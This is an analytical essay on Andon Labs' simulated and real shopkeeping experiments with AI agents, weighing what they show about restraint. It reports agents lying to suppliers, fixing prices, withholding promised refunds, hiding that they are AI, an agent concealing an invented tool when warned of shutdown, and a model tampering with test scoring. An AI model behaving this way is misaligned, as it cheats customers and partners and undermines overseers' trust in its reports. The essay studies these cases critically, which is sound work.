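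Sol, the winner, broke a price-fixing deal that it had proposed itself. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), the three agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day. If the three agents keep to $2.15 and share the sales equally, each sells 10 bottles and makes a $6.50 profit. If Sol charges $2.14 and sells all 30, it makes $19.20 and the others make nothing. Each agent has the same temptation, so such agreements tend to collapse. The Arena's instructions increase the temptation, because Andon Labs tells the agents to outperform one another and an agreement that everyone keeps leaves them tied.

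The same caution applies to the 11 truces that Opus 5 broke. An agent that breaks a price-fixing deal deceives its partners, but customers then pay less, so someone who cares only about buyers might prefer it to an agent that keeps the deal. The count also partly reflects how often Opus 5 negotiated, since an agent can only break truces it has made. Still, a supplier or business partner who expects an agent to keep its word would be right to worry about a model that broke more than five times as many agreements as the winner.

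Sol paid its customers about $109 in refunds per run, while Opus 5 paid about $1.40. The two machines may have received different numbers of complaints, but that could hardly explain a gap this large. Paying as much as Sol would have reduced Opus 5's balance by about 1.5%. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, with no clear penalty.

Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes when it bargained with suppliers. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later moved towards similar schemes, including proposals to set minimum prices or divide products among the sellers. Dividing products has much the same effect as fixing prices, because if only one machine sells Coke, nobody can undercut its price.

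Anthropic's claim about low deception could still be true. A model may answer a single user honestly but lie to a wholesaler after months of simulated competition, and an average over many short conversations can easily miss such lies. Anthropic had said that few of its tests of Mythos Preview involved both long tasks and other agents.

### Obedience or over-reach

Sky News wrote that Opus 4.6 had followed its instructions. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took and had named one measure of success. On this reading, the fault lies with the instruction. Nobody thinks people are dishonest in ordinary life because they lie when playing the board game Diplomacy, and a model that treats a simulated market as that kind of game may do no harm outside it.

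Anthropic partly accepts this reading. It says the system prompt was unusually direct in inviting an agent to pursue a single goal. It is not certain what part the wording played, but it warns developers to be more careful with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models when telling it to maximise one narrow measure. It does not expect such prompts to make more extreme intentional misuse much easier.

Companies face a similar problem with human managers, who may cut corners when their pay depends on one figure. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), Soltes and Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to study 20 models that each ran a simulated vending machine for a year, and they hope to start a discussion of AI safety as a question of management control. To keep managers honest, companies usually set rules and check the books as well as setting a target, but the agents in these simulations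 had a target and few rules.

One reason to call this over-reach is that an owner who tells a manager to do whatever it takes normally means hard work and hard bargaining within the law. He could not authorise the manager to keep Bonnie's $3.50, because the shop had promised it to her. Anthropic also says that it wants Claude to have good values of its own. If so, a ruthless instruction is a fair test of whether Claude keeps to those values under pressure.

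The agents' own words also weaken the defence that they were only obeying instructions. Opus 4.6 called a false excuse to Bonnie dishonest, Fable 5 called price-fixing illegal, and Opus 5 named the law against it. An employee who wrote such things in a diary and went ahead anyway could not easily claim to have misunderstood the boss. In Bonnie's case, the thought seems to have had some effect, because Opus 4.6 gave dishonesty as a reason for abandoning one of its plans. Elsewhere, such sentences may be only the sort of text that usually accompanies a business decision, with no influence on what the agents did.

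The instruction did not force the agents to cheat. GPT-5.5 competed in the same Arena as Opus 4.7 and won with clean tactics, and Opus 4.8, from the same company as Opus 4.7, no longer lied about refunds. The difference must lie in the models, presumably in their training. But the dishonest agents did not necessarily disobey, because an owner can permit several ways of making money and leave the choice to the manager.

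Fable 5's refusal to commit insurance fraud is a stronger objection. An agent that took "whatever it takes" literally would have committed the fraud whenever it expected a profit. Fable 5 ruled out some acts regardless of the instruction, and it could have ruled out price-fixing and false quotes too, as it briefly did before reversing that decision.

The threat of shutdown can't be the main cause either. Sky News presents the unpaid refunds as part of Opus 4.6's year with a single machine, before it turns to the Arena, where the prompt set agents against one another. An agent may also deceive people without any ruthless instruction. Luna, which ran a real shop, was told only to turn a profit within a budget, yet it didn't disclose that it was an AI when it recruited staff. That was much less serious than breaking a promise to pay, so the prompt's wording may still affect how serious an agent's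 deception is.

Mythos Preview's record elsewhere suggests that its conduct depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic searched 1,000 records of tests for dangerous capabilities and had a researcher review twenty that looked suspicious. In four of them, the final version of the model found a way to cheat but rejected it as unfair, in some cases accepting a score of zero. In two others, it weighed the same kind of choice and cheated, and in two more it tampered with the scoring system. The four refusals are restraint in the full sense, because the model saw that cheating would raise its score. But they come from a small, hand-picked set that contains as many cases in which it cheated.

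The most direct test would change only the instruction. Andon Labs could run Opus 4.7 or Opus 5 many times with the present wording, and as many times with an added sentence telling the agent to obey the law and keep its promises. If the added sentence stopped the lying and price-fixing, the agents had been doing what they took the owner to allow, and companies could prevent much of the trouble with a better prompt. If the lying and price-fixing continued, the agents could not be defended as merely following instructions. A third set of runs could use a plain request to run the machine profitably, which is closer to what most real owners would write.

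Even without that comparison, the two readings suit different acts. An owner who tells an agent to do whatever it takes has probably authorised it to raise the price of Kit Kats by 75% and to mark up goods sold to desperate rivals. The instruction doesn't authorise the agent to take part in a cartel, which could bring the owner a criminal charge, or to keep money it had promised to a customer. Those acts are over-reach, although the owner would deserve part of the blame for giving such an instruction.

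## What these designs can and cannot show about restraint

The record can be used to argue either that agents are restrained or that they are not, but each argument relies on an assumption that these experiments could barely test. The first argument is that agents must be restrained because they handled money in real shops for months and none is known to have tried to seize more. The second is that agents will lie and fix prices with real money because they did so for profit in simulations.

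### The reassuring argument

The agents had real money, but most of them could not spend it themselves. At one of the office machines that Andon Labs ran in 2025, a customer pretended to have a $1 million budget for new language algorithms. Andon Labs reports that the agent drafted an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some, but the email failed a human review and never went out.

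The claim that no agent tried to seize more depends on how closely people looked. In 2025, Andon Labs' staff could read almost every conversation with customers and used other language models to check the rest of the agents' output. Those models checked only short stretches of the record at a time, so they often could not tell whether an agent was telling the truth. The firm also periodically reviewed longer stretches, but Backlund says on Latent Space that they are probably still missing some things. A large transfer of money would have been hard to miss, but staff could have overlooked a slow build-up of contacts or favours.

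Some agents exceeded their authority, though they did so by giving power away. One set up its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman. But the two agents that ran a shop under a CEO agent for several months never tried to overrule or bypass it.

Andon Labs also never saw an agent refuse to be shut down, but this may mean little. In one log, Backlund caught an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 describing an Amazon ordering tool that did not exist. He warned it that Andon Labs might replace its model or shut it down, perhaps permanently. The agent thanked him and offered to stop using the tool, without admitting that it had made the tool up. It did not resist, but it could have resisted only with words, and it used them to keep up the false story.

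These observations show restraint only if an agent inclined to take more would have had the chance, recognised it and been able to act on it. Whether it had the chance depends mostly on who controlled the money.

### Access to money and human checks

Bengt, the agent with the freest access to money, was an assistant for Andon Labs' own office and did not run a shop. The firm built it from the same agent that runs its vending machines. On Latent Space, Petersson says the firm gave Bengt unlimited spending and email, a phone number, a camera, internet access and a terminal for writing and running programs, and that staff watched it closely.

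| Experiment | Sum at stake | Could the agent pay unaided? | Who could stop it | Was a larger prize within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench and Vending-Bench 2 | $500, simulated (up to $2,500 in a few runs) | Yes | Nobody during a run | Yes, by cheating suppliers and customers |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Simulated balances of up to about $7,400 in July 2026 | Yes | The management, if a rival reported it | Yes, through cartels and control of rivals |
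| Office shop, first month | $1,000 | No | Andon Labs, which received every order | No |
| Office shop, phase two | The shop's takings | No in 2025; on Amazon by June 2026 | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Little in 2025 |
| Seven office machines, 2025 | Over $14,000 in total sales | No | The person who made the final purchase | Little |
| Newsroom trial | $1,000 | At first no, then up to $80 an order | Joanna Stern, in the first week | Little |
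| San Francisco boutique | $100,000 | Yes | Andon Labs | Yes |
| Stockholm café | About $15,000 spent with suppliers | Yes | Andon Labs | Yes |
| Bengt, the office assistant | No set limit | Yes | Andon Labs | Yes |

In most of the real trials before 2026, an agent could not have taken much more than it was given, so those trials do not show that agents are restrained. In a 2026 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Petersson described a similar mistake in reasoning that GPT-5.5 made after it took over the Stockholm café. When Andon Labs asked the agent to justify the café's opening hours, it answered that they were ideal because there were no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time.

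The boutique, the café and Bengt are better evidence about restraint because their agents had both money and contacts. Even so, the agents had less to gain than it seems. Luna could hire people, but Fortune reports that they formally work for Andon Labs, so a larger staff would not have given Luna a workforce of its own.

These agents may also have lacked the ability to build up resources, whatever their inclinations. Luna lost its staff rota, and Mona ordered eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Andon Labs also runs internet radio stations, where language models choose the music and try to earn money. One station, run by Claude Opus 4.8, accepted $250 for an advertisement but tended to spend its income immediately, often on new songs.

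Bengt showed more initiative. When Andon Labs told it to make a modest sum of money, it immediately signed up on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, as both a worker and a customer, looking for jobs it could sell for more than it paid someone else to do them. It also started a design studio and tried to sell simple graphics for $100. Later, when the firm asked it to train a program to recognise the staff's faces, it offered to buy Backlund something from Amazon if he would stand in front of its camera. None of this was over-reach, because Bengt had been told to acquire both the money and the personal data.

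The real deployments have also produced few logs in which an agent turns down a gain because it is improper. Luna did not show this restraint when hiring, nor did Mona when applying for a licence.

Language models with bank cards and phones have run businesses for months without any known attempt to divert the money. This counts against the idea that any capable agent will grab resources as soon as it gets access to them. But it is little evidence of how an agent would act if it saw a large, improper gain and had a good chance of keeping it.

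### The alarming argument

The alarming argument is based on better evidence. In simulations, several Claude models broke promises, lied to suppliers and fixed prices, and some described their actions as wrong. On Latent Space, Petersson says that Andon Labs had run each model about ten times, and that the misconduct was frequent in recent Claude models and almost absent in those from OpenAI and Google.

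That difference may be smaller than it appears. Lies show up mainly in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and Petersson says he cannot read Grok's. He also acknowledges that OpenAI's models may be better at hiding bad behaviour. Price-fixing is easier to check because it shows up in the agents' emails. A month after the podcast, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price-fixing deal in the Arena and immediately broke it.

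The weaker step is assuming that a model will treat a real business as it treated a simulated one. TechRepublic cautions that Opus 5's simulated misconduct does not prove how it would behave in a live business. A model might cheat only because it has worked out that the customers do not exist.

### Which models suspected a simulation

In February 2026, Andon Labs raised the possibility that Claude Opus 4.6 knew it was in a simulation. A news report reprinted by Radio Royal states that Claude misbehaved because it knew it was in a game, but the researchers it quotes said only that it "seems likely" Claude had figured this out. According to Claude World, the firm was not particularly concerned at the time because the setting was simulated. By June, Petersson was calling the same model's behaviour concerning.

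Later models referred to the simulation more explicitly. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 was often aware of being in one. Sometimes it used this to excuse misconduct. At other times it wondered what punishment the simulation might contain, and avoided collusion for that reason. Claude Fable 5 considered not paying a customer's refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". But Andon Labs found that in another passage it had ruled out price-fixing as wrong even in a simulation.

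Nobody has published how often the shopkeeping agents suspected a simulation, and Petersson told Vending Times that it remains unclear whether the models in the July Arena round recognised the experiment. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, gives figures for other tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which ran the first office shop, recognised that it was being tested 1% to 2% of the time, and some experimental models trained with reinforcement learning did so 20.6% of the time. These tests differ from a year of selling drinks, so the figures can't be applied to the shops, but they suggest that the problem is growing. A model may also suspect a test without writing that it does.

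Andon Labs has tested whether believing it is in a simulation changes what a model does. Backlund says on Latent Space that when the firm told the Vending-Bench agent that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody, the agent behaved even worse. He doesn't name the model or say how many runs the test included, so the size of the effect is unknown.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes another experiment, which found the opposite. Covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed passages in which a model recognised a test from its reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had lacked them.

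The two results are compatible, because a model that learns a situation is artificial may behave better if it infers that someone is assessing its conduct, or worse if it infers that nobody can get hurt. In its added statement, Andon Labs stressed that nobody would be affected and did not mention anyone judging the agent's honesty. Researchers could separate the two effects by telling one group of agents that an examiner will assess their conduct, a second that no real person is involved, a third both things and a fourth neither.

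Until someone does this, agents' awareness of being tested could distort the simulations in either direction. The simulations exaggerate the danger if agents cheat because they think the customers are imaginary, and understate it if agents hold back because they expect to be graded. In his talk, Petersson also showed a chart from an Anthropic system card that plots how openly four models discuss being tested against how badly they behave. He concluded from it only that awareness changes behaviour.

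An agent may also be wrong about whether the business it is running is real. Petersson points out that nobody worries when a person kills someone in a video game, because people can tell games from life, but he would not bet that a model can. Developers train models in many simulations and often tell them that the situation is real. Backlund therefore asks whether a model that learned to see through such claims would recognise a real business. In 2026, frontier agents took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during tests, so real consequences alone do not produce restraint.

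### The same models in both settings

The best test of the alarming argument would be to compare how the same model behaves in a simulation and in a real shop. Nobody has published a controlled comparison, but a few models have worked in both.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 all ran the San Francisco boutique between March and June 2026, according to a dashboard Petersson showed in his talk. All three misbehaved to some degree in Andon Labs' simulations. In the boutique, Luna withheld from job applicants the fact that it was an AI, most likely while running on Sonnet 4.6. Accounts of the shop mention no cartels or invented supplier quotes.

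Luna was told to make a profit, but wasn't told to do whatever it takes, and had no rival agents with whom to fix prices. Luna's restraint is therefore not enough to conclude that these models behave better when the stakes are real.

Petersson, by contrast, described Google's models as well-behaved in simulation, but Mona, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro for its first months, posed as an Andon Labs employee to get an alcohol licence. Vending-Bench could not have revealed this behaviour because it has no licensing office. A model may behave well in a simulation only because the simulation doesn't include the situations in which it would misbehave.

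Andon Labs has begun to combine real and simulated settings. It copies a real business at a chosen moment, including everything the agent has done so far, and simulates what happens next. This gives the agent a real history and lets Andon Labs repeat the same decision many times. Petersson says the copied agents show much less sign of suspecting that they are in a simulation, especially in the first few steps.

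The first published trial of this kind involved a radio request. A station run by Gemini had played "Erika", best known as a marching song of Nazi Germany's army, and apologised after listeners explained its history. Andon Labs replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. Gemini sometimes noted the song's history and the need for care in its reasoning, then played it anyway.

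Twenty-five trials are enough to distinguish models this different, but not to show that a model will always refuse. A model that played the song 11% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of refusing all 25 requests.

Petersson also demonstrated a copy of the boutique, made just before he went on stage. He asked the agent whether it was in a simulation, and it answered that it ran a real store on Union Street. He took this as a sign that it suspected nothing, though an agent that suspected a test might give the same answer. The boutique's agent also refused an order to delete every file on its computer. Deleting the files would have damaged the business, so the refusal does not show that the agent would give up a profit.

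The method would be more informative about restraint if Andon Labs copied the boutique as it was just before Luna phoned its first applicants. It could then count how often each model disclosed that it was an AI, with and without a rule requiring disclosure. This would test for the same deception Luna practised in reality without misleading any applicants.

### Different instructions and single cases

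The experiments used different models, instructions and tools, any of which could explain a difference in conduct between two of them. The harsh prompts in Vending-Bench probably make agents look worse than they would in an ordinary shop. Petersson says on Latent Space that the firm has varied the prompts for some models. He reports, without giving figures, that agents stopped misbehaving when told that only their ethics counted, and still misbehaved sometimes under intermediate instructions. He defends the harsh prompts by saying that many people will give agents aggressive instructions, and that he isn't convinced a model should misbehave just because someone tells it to.

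Vending-Bench gives every model the same instructions and tools, which makes comparisons fairer. The founders acknowledge on Latent Space that their wording might still suit one model better than another without anyone noticing. They chose a simple scaffold to limit this, although it means that no particular model performs as well as it could.

Each real business also ran only once, which makes the absence of power-seeking less reassuring. If one deployment in three would eventually produce an attempt to seize resources, seven independent machines would still have about a 6% chance of showing none. The seven office machines were not fully independent, because they shared a designer and much of their software.

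A single case can also exaggerate a model's faults. In about two months under Gemini 3.1 Pro, the café spent $15,000 with suppliers and took in $9,000, a loss of $6,000 before fixed costs. Results improved a little after Andon Labs switched the café to GPT-5.5. But Gemini ran the café during its opening, when newspaper coverage brought unusual demand, so Petersson warns against treating the two periods as a fair comparison. The firm's answer to this problem, too, is to copy a business and repeat its decisions.

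### Customers who were in on the experiment

Andon Labs reports that people tried to fool each of the seven office machines, usually several times a day. Such pressure, which Anthropic's first shop also faced, probably makes agents look more pliable than they would be with ordinary customers. We learn less from it about over-reach, because people tempted the agents to give away things like tungsten cubes, and few offered them a dishonest way to make money. Anthropic's employees also stopped some over-reach, such as the onion contract, that strangers might have let through.

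Andon Labs acknowledges that relying on testers reduces realism. In 2025 it considered this worthwhile because it got safety testing from more than 500 users, and it said it might move to less hostile settings if models became aware of their unusual situation. The boutique and the café have since brought in the general public, though some of those customers also try to take advantage of the agents. One emailed Mona, an agent then running on Gemini, to claim a 99% discount, and Mona explained how to have a barista apply it.

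GPT-5.5 was much harder to fool. It turned down an influencer who claimed 17,000 followers and offered to promote the café in return for something free. Petersson thought the offer might have been worth taking. If so, the refusal was a missed opportunity, and counting it as restraint would make GPT-5.5 look more principled than the evidence supports.

### One firm and one measure of success

Andon Labs designed nearly all of these experiments and has several interests in how they turn out. Anthropic was an early customer for its private tests. Andon's founders say on Latent Space that they choose projects partly for fun, and that they had hoped a public test would attract attention and thereby bring in AI companies. Before Opus 4.6, they routinely asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search the records for anything worth tweeting about.

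This search for good stories probably exaggerates how often agents do something bizarre or sinister, because uneventful months don't attract readers. It can also miss misconduct, since the founders relied on one Claude product to notice it in other Claude models. Petersson also hopes that showing people what agents can do will make a pause in AI development seem less ridiculous, which gives him a reason to stress alarming results.

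Commercial ties could instead lead the firm to protect Anthropic, its customer. Petersson told Latent Space that he could say about Mythos Preview only what Anthropic had already put in its system card. But the firm has repeatedly published results that embarrass Anthropic, so there is little sign of such protection. Petersson defends the publicity as part of the firm's purpose, arguing that policymakers and researchers can't make good decisions if they think of AI systems as mere chatbots. Fuller logs would let outsiders check whether the published episodes are typical.

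The scoring in Vending-Bench 2 probably makes cheating look more profitable than it is. An agent that doesn't pay a refund ends with a higher balance, and the customer cannot take it to court, whereas a real shop might lose its reputation or its licence. Petersson replies that such incentives exist in real life too, since someone who commits tax fraud and escapes detection keeps the money. He wants to see whether agents misbehave when it pays and nobody has asked them to.

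It is reasonable to test whether an agent shows restraint, but its final balance alone is not enough to judge this. If one agent pays customers $500 in promised refunds and an otherwise identical agent does not, the second finishes $500 ahead, so a developer choosing by final balance would pick the agent that broke its promises.
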